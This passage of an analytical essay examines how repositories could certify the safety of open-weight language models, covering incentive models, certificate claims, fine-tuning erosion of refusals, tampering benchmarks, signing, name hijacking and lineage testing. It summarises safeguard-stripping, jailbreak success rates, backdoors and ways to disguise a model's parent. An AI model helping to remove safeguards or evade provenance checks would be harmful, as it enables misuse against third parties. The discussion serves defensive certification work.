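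Even a perfectly accurate label does not prevent harm to people other than the model's user. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of uncensored models in cybercrime, lists malware, scams and child sexual abuse material among the things these models can produce. Bengio and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

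It is hard to measure how often this happens because the models run on private computers. WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* therefore relies on anecdotes, including one about a member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building. After members of the US House of Representatives saw a demonstration of abliterated models in April 2026, one member spoke of a black market. However, WYSU (2026), which carried the same report, noted that the models are available on Hugging Face and GitHub, which are public platforms.

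### When safety is a small part of the reward

If many downloaders are indifferent to safety, the numbers in the running example change. Suppose that only 30% of an uploader's reward depends on safety in the way described earlier, and the other 70% comes from people who will adopt an unsafe model as readily as a safe one. A model that everyone knows to be safe is still worth 100. One that everyone knows to be unsafe is now worth

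70 + 0.3 × 40 = 82,

and an unmarked model, when half the models are safe, is worth

70 + 0.3 × 70 = 91.

The dental firm can still earn 75 from its closed service, but an unmarked model on the repository is worth at least 82, even if every other model there is unsafe. The firm therefore publishes openly, so there is no exit and no adverse selection.

The firm may still neglect safety even if the repository offers a free certificate that is always accurate. Suppose the firm has not yet done its safety work, which would cost 20. While downloaders can't see the result, the work earns it almost nothing. With the work and the certificate, the firm earns 100 − 20 = 80. Without them it earns 82, so it skips the work, because visible safety brings in only 18 more than it would otherwise earn.

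The outcome depends on how much of the reward is tied to safety:

| Share of reward that depends on safety | Value if known to be unsafe | Value if unmarked, half the models safe | Do safe uploaders stay? | Gain from visible safety, against a cost of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40 | 70 | No | 60: the work pays |
| 60% | 64 | 82 | Yes, unless downloaders assume that unmarked models are unsafe | 36: the work pays |
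| 35% | 79 | 89.5 | Yes | 21: the work just pays |
| 30% | 82 | 91 | Yes | 18: the work does not pay |

At 35%, nobody leaves, but a certificate still makes careful work worthwhile. A repository can therefore justify certification without proving that anyone has left, as long as uploaders would gain more from visible safety than safety costs them. The experiment that shows test results on a random half of pages would help determine this. Showing that a model is safe raises its value by 43% in the top row, from 70 to 100, and by about 10% in the bottom row.

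Harm to people who never download a model widens the gap between the uploader's benefit from safety work and the total benefit. If an unsafe model in the 30% case causes 10 worth of such harm, safety work would produce 28 in benefits at a cost of 20, but the uploader would receive only 18 and still decline to do it. A payment of 3 for each certified model would change that decision, because the uploader would then earn 83 with the work and 82 without it. A charge of 3 on each unsafe model would also change it. Where downloaders prefer a model without refusals, safety work reduces the uploader's reward, so the payment or charge would have to be larger.

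### Matching the remedy to the finding

A repository can have several of these problems at once, so its operator should go through the table separately for malicious files, refusals, backdoors and serious misuse. For refusals on Hugging Face, there is much better evidence of shared ignorance and harm to outsiders than of adverse selection.

| Finding | Diagnosis | Remedy that fits |
|---|---|---|
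| Uploaders predict test results better than outsiders do, downloaders reward safety, and careful developers leave but would return if they could prove their models safe | Adverse selection | A certificate based on an audit that unsafe models seldom pass |
| Uploaders could make their models safer but do not, because nobody sees or sufficiently rewards the work | Moral hazard | A certificate if visible safety would repay the work; otherwise a subsidy or a minimum standard |
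| Neither uploaders nor outsiders can predict the results | Shared ignorance | Cheap testing tools, or tests that the repository runs and publishes itself |
| Downloaders look for safety-stripped models and find them under accurate labels | Demand for unsafe models | Models with fewer pointless refusals; a safety certificate will not change these downloaders' choice |
| People who never chose the model suffer the damage | External harm | Limits on hosting, legal liability, or removal of dangerous knowledge before release |

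## Deciding what a safety certificate can claim

A certifier who calls the dental model "safe" tells downloaders very little, because the word could refer to its files, its refusals, hidden behaviour or the harm someone could do with it. Nobody could disprove the claim either, because if the model later gave a dangerous answer, the certifier could reply that they had only meant the files. A certificate is more useful if it names the model versions it covers and makes a claim narrow enough for a stranger to check.

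A certifier could reasonably offer any of five claims:

1. The files are safe to load.
2. This exact checkpoint (one saved version of the weights) refused harmful requests at a measured rate.
3. The auditor searched for backdoors by stated methods and found none.
4. Harm stays below a limit after tampering with a stated budget.
5. The developer followed a stated process.

### What would prove each claim false

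Showing that opening the files runs hidden code is enough to disprove the claim about them. The claim's wording matters, because "the scanner found nothing" was true of the two malicious pickle models that sat on Hugging Face for months. A better claim is that the files use a format that stores only numbers and text, and that the auditor has read the text, including the chat template. Anyone can check this, but it doesn't cover flaws in the program that opens the files, so the certificate should name the program and its version.

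A refusal rate records the result of a test, so one harmful answer does not disprove it. If the dental model refused 376 of 400 harmful requests, its 94% rate already accounts for the 24 it did not refuse. To disprove the rate, a critic would have to repeat the test with the same settings, kinds of request and judge, and get a clearly different result.

Measured safety depends a good deal on which judge labels a model's answers. Han and Takahashi, who audited public fine-tunes and built a patch to restore their safety, used three language models as judges. All three agreed on only 22.4% of the answers. When the researchers relied on a single judge instead of the majority, the patch sometimes appeared to reduce safety.

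The wording of the requests can matter even more. GLM-5.3 is a large open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026. Anthropic, an American developer of closed models, tested it in September. As released, it refused harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's own models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. But Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in Anthropic's own account, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The 64% came from a misleading prompt alone, with no change to the weights. A clinic that puts a model in front of the public needs to know how it responds to people who try to trick it, which a refusal rate for plain requests doesn't measure.

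The backdoor claim is that the auditor searched for backdoors using the stated methods and found none. It remains true even if another researcher later finds a backdoor using a new method. It is false only if the auditor skipped part of the search or missed a backdoor that the stated methods reveal when someone repeats them. Many downloaders will nevertheless read the claim as a promise that the model has no backdoor. A certifier can discourage this reading by reporting how many deliberately planted backdoors the same methods caught.

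A certifier takes the largest risk with the tampering claim, since one person who exceeds the harm limit within the budget disproves it. The process claim is much safer, because only the developer's records or a witness could show that the developer skipped a step.

The process claim also provides the least information about the model. Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai would publish GLM-5.3's weights about two weeks after announcing the model, once it had completed security assessments and strengthened its safeguards. Gabriel Wagner of the consultancy Concordia AI told them that, to his knowledge, no Chinese lab had publicly justified a delay in this way before. If Z.ai did everything it promised, a certificate confirming this would be true, and Anthropic's results would not contradict it. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai had also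 trained the model specifically to find software vulnerabilities, a fact that a standard limited to pre-release testing would not cover. A process claim still helps somewhat against moral hazard, because it shows that somebody did the work.

| Claim | What would disprove it | After fine-tuning | After merging | After quantization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files safe to load | Opening them runs hidden code | Scan the new files | Scan the new files | Scan the new files and read the chat template |
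| Measured refusal rate | A repeat of the test gives a clearly different rate | Lapses | Lapses | Lapses until someone retests the copy |
| No backdoor found | The auditor skipped a method, or a repeat finds one | Lapses | Lapses; the other model may bring a backdoor with it | Lapses |
| Harm limit after tampering | One attack within the budget exceeds the limit | Holds for whatever remains of the budget | Lapses, unless the budget counts the other model's training | Holds if the budget allows for quantization |
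| Stated process | Records show a missing step | Still true of the original developer; says nothing about the derivative | Same | Same |

### What fine-tuning does to refusals

The finding that fine-tuning on harmless examples can weaken a model's refusals goes back to Qi and colleagues (2023). A dental firm that trains a model on appointment questions may therefore weaken its refusals without intending to. Han and Takahashi's audit shows how much the effect varies among derivatives that third parties have published.

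The researchers began with text models of one to two billion parameters released since September 2024 and took the four with the most fine-tunes on Hugging Face in January 2026. These four had 2,688 derivatives. A keyword filter kept 1,298 whose model cards used terms for fine-tuning or safety, and the researchers used a language model to check whether each card documented the model's task, method, training data and any safety measures. They then chose a varied set by hand, mostly from the models with better documentation. They tested eight models from the Llama-3.2-1B family and four derivatives of Qwen3-1.7B, comparing each with the original developer's instruction-trained model.

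The tests used 15 public benchmarks with 12,538 prompts. Five benchmarks covered harmful requests in general, five help with cyberattacks, three needless refusals and two general ability. The safety score is 100 minus the percentage of harmful attempts that succeed, averaged over the five benchmarks for harmful requests in general. Meta's instruction-trained Llama model scored 55.8, and the eight others averaged 4.9 points lower, at 50.9. The original Qwen model scored 64.0, and its derivatives averaged 64.7.

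Neither average would help predict the result for the next derivative. Changes in the Llama group ranged from a loss of 17.5 points to a gain of 6.2. The model with the largest loss, Llama-3.2-1B before instruction training, is not a fine-tune of the instruction-trained model. Han and Takahashi included it to see whether their patch would help it too. Without it, the mean loss is 3.1 points.

The Qwen average depends just as heavily on one model. A derivative trained to call software functions gained 18.5 points, while the other three lost 5.2 on average. The function-calling model's score for accepting harmless requests also fell by 29.7 points. A certificate that reported only refusals of harmful requests would make this model look like a large improvement.

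The makers' descriptions were a poor guide to how much safety a model lost. A Llama derivative trained on a content-safety dataset lost 14.2 points, while one whose maker had set out to remove its refusals lost only 1.9. A Qwen model for competitive programming lost 13.5, about five times as much as one deliberately trained on harmful data. Some of this may be noise, given how often the judges disagreed. These models are also very small and were not very safe to begin with. But the results for larger models were also mixed. Four derivatives of an 8-billion-parameter Llama gained 1.4 points on average, and four of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen lost 2.3. All these groups are small and hand-picked, and they include deliberately unsafe models, so Han and Takahashi say their averages do not estimate the loss across Hugging Face.

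A certifier therefore can't extend the original model's certificate to its derivatives with a standard deduction of, say, five points. Inspecting the weights and finding little change may not justify skipping the tests either. Han and Takahashi tried a similar check, comparing the internal direction associated with refusal before and after fine-tuning, and found that the change in direction was only weakly related to the overall loss. In the competitive programming model, that direction had hardly changed.

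Model cards rarely supply the missing safety information. According to the paper's appendix, the language model found notes about safety on 147 (11%) of the 1,298 cards that passed the keyword filter. In some of these notes, the makers announce that they removed the refusals.

A deployer can sometimes repair the damage. Han and Takahashi's patch, a small addition to the weights, raised the safety score of the Llama group by 8.5 points on average. It also made the models slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests, and three of the eight models had a lower average score across all four kinds of test. A patched model needs its own test because it is a new checkpoint.

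Merging creates at least as much uncertainty as fine-tuning. If somebody averages the dental model with a storytelling model, half of every weight comes from a model that the auditor never saw. Even if both models were certified, their certificates would not cover the combination, which nobody has tested. Quantization is less disruptive because rounding moves each weight only slightly. A 4-bit copy will usually behave much like the original, but it may answer some requests that the original only narrowly refused. The copy's maker can check for this by running the 400 requests again in an evening.

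The dental firm has a financial reason to care about quantized copies. Suppose its original files carry a believable certificate, but some users take 4-bit copies made by other people, which downloaders treat as unmarked models. If every other safe uploader has a certificate or has left, unmarked models are worth 40. When a share *c* of the firm's users take certified files, open release brings it

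100*c* + 40(1 − *c*) = 40 + 60*c*.

The firm's closed service is worth 75, so it publishes only if at least 58.3% of its users take certified files. If only half do, open release is worth 70, and the firm chooses the closed service even though its certificate is free and accurate. This assumes that downloaders trust a copy no more because its original is certified, which is probably too pessimistic. The firm can avoid the problem by publishing its own 4-bit copy and having the auditor test both the copy and the original.

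### Measuring harm after tampering

An auditor can also start from the assumption that somebody will alter the model, and measure how bad the result can get. The certificate then needs a budget, because Casper and colleagues are surely right that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards. The claim has this form:

the greatest harm score that any permitted change can produce ≤ the limit.

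To decide which changes are permitted, the auditor has to specify the attacker's data, computing time and skill. Data means the number and kind of harmful examples the attacker has. Skill covers the techniques the attacker knows and how many times they can retry with different settings. An auditor who tries one technique once has measured only the model's resistance to an unskilled attacker.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters against nine kinds of tampering, from harmless fine-tuning to deliberate attacks. The researchers tried each kind of tampering on each model 40 times, with different settings. An automatic judge scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 according to how compliant, specific and convincing they were. The researchers recorded the worst result among the attempts that lowered the model's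 score on a general knowledge test by no more than 10%.

The condition about general knowledge is needed because crude tampering can leave a model willing to answer anything but too damaged to give useful help. When Hossain and colleagues removed the condition altogether, some models appeared very harmful even though they had lost much of their ability.

With the condition in place, each of the 21 models had a worst score above 0.74. Five were versions of one Llama model that other researchers had hardened against tampering. If a repository had set a limit of 0.7 on this test, none of the 21 could have received a certificate. That does not make all of them dangerous, since a very small model can write a convincing answer that is wrong. A model might also pass on one measure of harm and fail on another, because the scores under tampering had correlations of only 0.54 to 0.71 with three other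 measures.

A repository should be particularly wary of a developer's own figures on tamper resistance. Papers often report that a defence withstands thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but according to a review by Casper and colleagues, which Hossain and colleagues cite, the best defences last only several hundred steps when other people attack them.

Weakening the refusals of a much larger model, GLM-5.3, took Anthropic about 2,200 hours of GPU time, worth some $4,400, according to ITmedia's *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ*. The altered model refused 3%, 2% and 12% of the requests in three public benchmarks. It did as well as the original on scientific tests and lost only a few per cent on some hacking tests. Anthropic sells closed models, so it benefits when open ones look dangerous. But a criminal group could easily afford the GPU time, and hackers could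 get plenty of help even from the unaltered GLM-5.3.

An attacker also has to pay only once, because anyone who strips a model's safeguards can upload the result for everyone else to use for free. Sokhansanj's count of 8,608 pages for models with weakened safeguards suggests that many people are willing to do this. A budget of $5,000 therefore doesn't mean that each misuser needs $5,000. A tampering claim does little to protect against malicious use unless the budget exceeds what any likely attacker would spend.

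OpenAI's test of gpt-oss set the limit differently, by comparing the maliciously fine-tuned model with models already available. This measures the harm the release would add, which is the right thing for a developer to consider when deciding whether to publish. It is less suitable for a certificate because the limit rises whenever somebody releases a more dangerous model, so a model that failed could later pass without having changed.

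Some developers try to leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data, so that an attacker who removes the model's refusals gains little. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues filtered out material related to biological weapons. Casper and colleagues report that the filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model, but also discarded many harmless documents. It is hard to say why filtering worked here but not for gpt-oss, because developers often don't publish how much data they filtered.

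Filtering training data seems to work best when it removes a whole field of science. Casper and colleagues found that it gives less lasting protection against toxic language or a willingness to comply with harmful requests, which depend little on specialised knowledge. It is not yet clear how well filtering works for hacking, since attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. A tampering certificate should therefore name the kind of harm it covers, because a claim about biological weapons might hold for years even if anyone could adapt the same model to help scammers within days.

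A more modest tampering claim would help the many people who fine-tune models without bad intentions. An auditor could fine-tune a model several times on ordinary business data and report how far its refusal rate falls. That report would have helped the dental firm choose a base model. The claim covers only accidents, so the fine-tuning budget can be small. Each later round of fine-tuning reduces what the certificate still covers. If a model withstands 2,000 harmless examples and the firm trains on 500, the certificate covers at most another 1,500 of the same kind.

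### Does it make sense to certify weights that anyone can alter?

A critic could accept every test so far and still argue that certifying an open-weight model is meaningless, because any owner can remove the property that the certificate describes. The released version of GLM-5.3 refused about as often as Anthropic's models, but after somebody spent $4,400 modifying it, it refused hardly anything.

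This is a good argument against claiming that a model cannot do harm, but it doesn't apply to someone who wants to run the certified files unchanged. The dental clinic wants to keep its assistant's refusals. It needs to know whether the assistant will tell an anxious teenager how many painkillers are too many, and whether the download contains a trojan. An altered copy elsewhere doesn't change either answer, as long as the clinic can confirm that it has the certified files by comparing its files' fingerprints with theirs.

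The certificate does not restrain malicious downloaders, who will ignore it, so a regulator worried about biological weapons should not be reassured by a 94% refusal rate. People may also read a narrow certificate as a broad one, particularly if the repository reduces it to a green tick. The certificate should therefore state plainly that it does not cover deliberate alteration.

### A sample certificate

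The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already publishes statements about individual open-weight models that have some of the features a safety certificate should have. Its assessment of GLM-5.2 names one model, gives the model's release date (16 June 2026) and the assessment's completion date (8 July), and reports separate findings on capability and safeguards. It also discloses that the model's safeguards allowed help with developing cyber exploits. Naming the version matters because results can change from one version to the next. On one of Anthropic's tests of whether models can take control of software, GLM-5.2 never succeeded, while GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% of tasks.

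A certificate for the dental model might read as follows. All its details are invented.

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Scope | Dental Assistant 8B, version 1.2, in English. Covers the 16-bit weights and the firm's own 4-bit copy, which the attached file fingerprints identify |
| Date | Example Audits tested both versions on 14–25 September 2026 and issued this certificate on 5 October 2026 |
| Files | Both versions contain only numbers and text. The auditor read the chat template and found no hidden commands. Opening the files in the two programs listed in the annex started no other program |
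| Plain harmful requests | The 16-bit version refused 376 of 400 (94%) and the 4-bit copy 364 of 400 (91%). The weakest category was misuse of medicines, where the 4-bit copy refused 39 of 50 (78%) |
| Misleading harmful requests | The 16-bit version refused 122 of 200 (61%) and the 4-bit copy 116 of 200 (58%) |
| Harmless requests | The 16-bit version answered 192 of 200 (96%) and the 4-bit copy 190 of 200 (95%) |
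| Backdoors | The auditor found none by the methods in the annex. The same methods caught 14 of 20 backdoors planted in test copies |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | After five separate fine-tunes of the 16-bit version, each on 2,000 harmless examples from clinics, refusals of plain harmful requests fell to between 72% and 90% |
| Limits | Does not cover deliberate tampering, adapters, merges, copies made by others, or the accuracy of dental advice. The auditor did not assess the firm's development process |
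| Expiry | 5 October 2027, or as soon as the certifier confirms a serious failure. A new version needs a new certificate |

The certificate lists results for the 4-bit copy separately because the student with the laptop will use that copy. A clinic that opens its assistant to the public needs the figures for misleading requests more than the 94%, but those figures will embarrass the firm, and it may ask the auditor to leave them out. The firm could instead pay for a version that resists such requests better, and a certificate should encourage that kind of work.

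The certificate expires because people find new ways to trick models and better ways to look for backdoors. The weights don't change, and the dental model will always have refused 376 of those 400 requests. But after a year, the certifier has no good reason to think that a fresh audit would find as few problems as the old one did.

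## Establishing which model is being certified and where it came from

A clinic that downloads the dental model needs to know whether its files are the ones the auditor tested. The auditor needs to know which earlier model the firm started from, because a flaw in that model may have carried over. Four steps, taken in order, can answer most of both questions, though none of them shows that a model is safe.

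| Step | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | These are exactly the files the auditor tested | Who made them |
| Signature | The holder of a particular key or account vouched for these files | Whether the signer made the model, and how carefully |
| Declared lineage | Which parent and changes the uploader admits to | Whether the declaration is true |
| Lineage test | The model probably descends from the named parent | What the changes did to its safety |

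### Hashes and signatures

The file fingerprints in the sample certificate are cryptographic hashes. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, but changing even one of the 8 billion weights gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. The clinic can compute the hashes of its own files in a minute or so and compare them with those in the certificate. If they match, it doesn't matter whether the files came from the firm's page or a stranger's. The clinic should check every file, because a changed chat template can do harm even when the weights are unchanged.

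A hash doesn't show who published it, and an attacker who can replace a model on a web page can often replace the hash printed beside it. A digital signature makes an undetected replacement harder. The signer computes the signature from the files' hashes with a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key.

Small uploaders tend to lose their keys, and downloaders seldom know whose key is whose. Sigstore, a free signing service for open-source software, therefore uses logins. The uploader logs in through a provider such as Google or GitHub, and Sigstore links a short-lived key to that account and records the signature in a public log. To check a model's signature with the commands in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, a person enters the signer's expected identity and the login provider that confirms it. If somebody other than the dental firm signed the files, the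 check fails.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) offers a free model-signing tool that can use Sigstore. According to *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025), the tool works with models of any file format and size. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF has also brought signing to Kaggle, Google's site for models and datasets.

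It is hard to tell how many other developers sign their models. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports of ten widely downloaded model families from 2025 and found no mention of provenance methods. But one of those families was NVIDIA's Nemotron-Nano, so a developer may well sign models without discussing it in a report.

Google (2025) describes signing as a way to verify that an application uses exactly the model its developers created. This is true only if the developers signed the model and nobody tampered with it first. If someone poisoned the training data, the finished model would still carry a valid signature. The careless rival can also sign his model as easily as the dental firm can sign its own.

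### Names that change hands

Software often fetches a model by its address on the repository, such as DentalFirm/Dental-Assistant-8B, without checking who now holds the account. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that anyone could register the name of a deleted Hugging Face account.

Suppose the dental firm closes and deletes its account. A stranger registers the name, recreates the model page at the old address and uploads a malicious model. The next time a clinic's server fetches the model, it gets the stranger's files, even though nobody at the clinic has changed the code. The stranger holds the firm's genuine name, so the attack doesn't depend on downloaders misreading it, as imitating a well-known publisher would.

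SecurityWeek reports that attackers can also exploit a model's old name after its owner transfers the model. Some cloud companies' model catalogues can be vulnerable too, because they fetch models by name. Unit 42 reported the problem to Google, Microsoft and Hugging Face, and warned that it remained a threat to anyone who identified models by name alone.

The clinic can protect itself by having its software compare the files' hashes with those in the certificate before loading them. Checking the signature also helps, but it is less reliable because if the firm signed with an email address at its own domain and later let the domain expire, whoever bought the domain might be able to sign as the firm. A repository could prevent the attack on model addresses by never giving a used name to a new owner.

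### Declared parents

Hugging Face lets uploaders name a model's parent, but the field is optional and nobody verifies it, according to *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026), a report on a lineage tool by two independent developers. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen, 2024) found that over 60% of the site's models lacked information about their heritage. The site had only about a million models then, so the share may have changed.

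A wrong entry is not necessarily deliberate. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe et al., 2026) mentions omissions, mistakes and third-party re-uploads. Someone who quantizes a re-uploaded model may name that copy as the parent without knowing where it came from.

The declaration is more useful as a bill of materials, which lists everything that went into a product. CycloneDX and SPDX, two common formats for software bills of materials, also have fields for AI models. The dental model's list would give the base model's name and hashes, the fine-tuning method, the datasets and their versions, and the program and settings that produced the 4-bit copy. The hashes are essential because developers often publish several versions of a model under similar names.

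An auditor can check the base model and the conversion settings, but confirming which data the firm used is much harder. Cryptographers have worked on proofs that a developer trained a model as stated. Casper and colleagues think these proofs currently require far too much computation for models with billions of parameters.

If downloaders took a certified parent as proof of safety, the rival could raise the value of his unsafe model from 40 to 100 by typing the parent's name into a form. This is just as easy for him as for an honest uploader, so the entry can't serve as a signal of safety.

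Other uploaders want to hide a parent model, perhaps to avoid its licence or to take credit for its abilities. Bin Adil and Aamir recall that in June 2024 outsiders showed that Llama3-V had copied substantially from another project, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. When the parent is hidden, a downloader who hears about a flaw in it has no reason to suspect the copy.

### Comparing answers

An auditor can check a model's declared parent by comparing how the two models respond to the same prompts. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, give two models the same short, random pieces of text and record how often both predict the same next token. The test avoids openings like "To be or not to", which nearly every model would continue with "be".

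Unrelated models also agree fairly often, so the auditor needs controls, meaning similar models that are certainly not the suspect's parents. Suppose that on 500 prompts a suspect agrees with its claimed parent 62% of the time and with the closest control 50% of the time. The average of the two rates is 56%, so the standard error of the difference (roughly how far chance would typically move it) is

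√(0.56 × 0.44 × 2/500) = 0.031.

The observed difference of 0.12 is about 3.8 standard errors. If the suspect were no closer to the claimed parent than to the control, a difference this large would occur about once in 15,000 tests. Both rates come from the same prompts, some of which are easier to agree on than others. The calculation treats the rates as coming from separate sets of prompts, so it probably understates the strength of the evidence slightly.

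If the uploader named no parent, the auditor may have to try many candidate parents. With 20 unrelated candidates and a 5% risk of a false match for each, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, if the errors are independent. Nikolić and colleagues therefore pick the model that agrees most with the suspect. If that model is a control, they report no match. Otherwise, they test whether it agrees with the suspect more than every other candidate and control does, by a margin larger than chance would explain.

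The Holm–Bonferroni correction keeps the overall risk of a false positive at 5%. With 20 candidates and 10 controls, the auditor compares the leading candidate with 29 other models and sorts the comparisons from the strongest evidence to the weakest. For the strongest, the probability of so large a lead arising by chance must be at most 0.05/29, or about 0.0017. The limit for the next is 0.05/28, and so on up to 0.05 for the weakest. If any comparison exceeds its limit, the auditor names no parent. If a suspect model agrees 62% of the time with one candidate and at most 50% with any other model, that candidate passes easily, and would still pass if compared with 700 other models.

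Using more prompts can make the auditor more likely to name the wrong parent. Suppose the closest control agrees with the suspect 58% of the time because it was trained on much the same data as the candidate. If the candidate leads it by 4 points, that lead is only 1.3 standard errors on 500 prompts, so the auditor names no parent. On 3,000 prompts the same lead is 3.2 standard errors, and the auditor names the candidate even if the real parent is a third model left out of the test.

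Nikolić and colleagues saw this effect in two collections from Hugging Face, one built around 10 pretrained models of 1 to 4 billion parameters and the other around 57 smaller ones. Increasing the number of prompts from 500 to 2,000 raised the share of derivatives the test identified from 81% to 89% in the first collection and from 56% to 77% in the second. But the share of positive results that were correct fell from 100% to 98% in the first and from 95% to 92% in the second.

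The choice of controls mattered more. With only four randomly chosen controls, about 55% of the positive answers were correct in the first collection and under 10% in the second, which included specialised medical and coding models. An auditor checking the dental model should therefore include other medical models among the controls.

### A stricter test of answers

*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) uses multiple-choice questions instead. It looks for questions to which the parent model consistently gives the same wrong answer and an unrelated model seldom does. A shared wrong answer is better evidence of descent than a shared right one, much as identical errors in two pupils' homework suggest copying. On 40 such questions, the instruction-trained version of Qwen-2.5-7B gave the same answer as its parent 39 times. Qwen3-1.7B, which the paper treats as unrelated, did so 10 times,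 the number expected from guessing among four options.

The researchers tested 770 pairs from 56 public models, and 98 of those pairs were related. At a threshold that wrongly classified 1% of unrelated pairs as related, Stemma identified 87.8% of the related pairs, while the method of Nikolić and colleagues identified 19.4%. The older method scored low mostly because the researchers often gave plain text to the parent and chat-formatted text to the derivative. When both models received plain text, the older method ranked the pairs slightly better than Stemma. An auditor who uses it should therefore give both models text in the same format. Stemma's inventors also designed this comparison, so an independent repeat would be useful.

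Even at Stemma's error rates, many of the declarations that fail the test could be true. Suppose 1,000 uploaders name a certified parent and 900 are telling the truth. The test would confirm about 790 true declarations and one false one. Of the 209 it failed to confirm, 110 would be true. A failed test is therefore a good reason to compare the weights, but it isn't enough to accuse the uploader of lying.

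Agreement between two models' answers also can't show which came first, because it is the same in both directions. Ogawa and colleagues instead infer the order from the probability each model assigns to examples of the fine-tuning data. The dental model, trained on appointment transcripts, assigns them a higher probability than its parent does, and its own descendants tend to inherit the increase. On 25 small family trees, the method named the correct parent for 74% of models, compared with about 17% for guessing in a tree of seven. The auditor must know the possible training tasks and have every model in the tree, conditions rarely met on a public repository.

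### Comparing weights

A repository's auditor can usually tell whether one model was derived from another by comparing their weights directly. Fine-tuning tends to change each weight only slightly, whereas models trained from different random starting points have almost no position-by-position resemblance, even if they have the same shape. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool samples the same positions in both models and calculates the cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two sets of numbers have the same pattern and about 0 if they are unrelated. A 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B scored 0.998 against its parent and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

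The tool takes about two minutes to check a model with 7 billion parameters, and reads 100 to 300 megabytes of it. At that speed, one computer would need about seven hours to check the 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives that appear each day. Checking each model against its declared parent requires far fewer comparisons than mapping a whole repository by comparing its models with one another, which Casper and colleagues call intractable.

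Bin Adil and Aamir tried the tool on models whose publishers had documented the parents. It identified the right parent for all 13 models that they scored and produced no false matches in 107 comparisons between unrelated models. This is encouraging, but 13 models is a small sample. A tool that found only 80% of parents would still get all 13 right in about one in 18 such tests.

A similarity score also needs a baseline. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B in how widely the weights vary from layer to layer. Huawei denied deriving its model from Alibaba's. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, people argued about the number alone for days, until someone compared it with scores for unrelated pairs of models, which ranged from roughly 0.3 to 0.7. The comparison made the score look unusual but did not prove copying.

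Horwitz and colleagues use weights to recover whole family trees of models. They measure the distance between every pair of models and group those that are close together. To decide which of two related models came first, they measure how many extreme values the weights contain, since that number usually falls during fine-tuning. An algorithm then chooses the set of parent–child links that best fits both measurements.

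The researchers tested the method on more than 500 models, mostly for image recognition. It recovered every link in one group of 105 models with LoRA adapters of varying rank, and 94% in a group of fully fine-tuned models. For a mixture of the two types, the paper gives both 83% and 90%. It also recovered all but one of the links between five versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Quantizing half the models lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point. However, the researchers had to specify whether each model came from general training or from fine-tuning, and the algorithm assumes that every model has only one parent.

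### Merging, distillation and disguise

A merged model has at least two parents, and an auditor can sometimes work out how much each contributed. Suppose a certain weight is 0.24 in the dental model, 0.20 in a storytelling model and 0.23 in a merge of the two. If the dental model's share is *a*, then

0.24*a* + 0.20(1 − *a*) = 0.23,

so *a* is 0.75. One weight could mislead, so Bin Adil and Aamir find the shares that best fit about half a million of them. For one merge of three models, the published recipe gave shares of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and the tool estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291.

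The auditor has to supply the list of possible parents, though, and an incomplete list gives misleading results. When Bin Adil and Aamir left out one model's true parent, the tool assigned a share of 0.44 to a grandparent. The tool also can't decompose merges that change the number of layers.

In distillation, a developer trains a new model on another model's answers. The new model inherits no weights, so comparing weights can't reveal the connection, but comparing answers might. Zhang and colleagues included distilled models among Stemma's related pairs. However, the 87.8% figure also covers fine-tunes, merges and quantized copies, so it doesn't measure how often the method recognises distillation.

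An uploader who wants to hide a model's parent can also rearrange its weights. For example, reordering the units inside a layer and adjusting the next layer to match leaves the model's answers unchanged, but its weights no longer line up with the parent's. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool therefore also compares singular values, numbers that describe a matrix as a whole and do not change when its rows are reordered. A model that matches on singular values but not position by position deserves suspicion. According to *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026), extensive further training and the removal of whole parts of a network can both weaken evidence from weights. The Stemma paper and Nikolić and colleagues did not test their methods against uploaders who adapt a model specifically to evade them.

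A developer can make later detection easier by planting a secret mark in a model before release, usually a prompt that only that model and its descendants answer in a particular way. *DNF* (2026) reports tests in which fine-tuning completely removed one older kind of mark, while another survived every time. The first kind also largely disappeared from merges in which the marked model made up about half. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) describes a mark with built-in error correction that remained readable under four merging methods when the marked model's share was 40%. A certifier could ask a base model's developer to add such a mark, but that can't help with models already in circulation.

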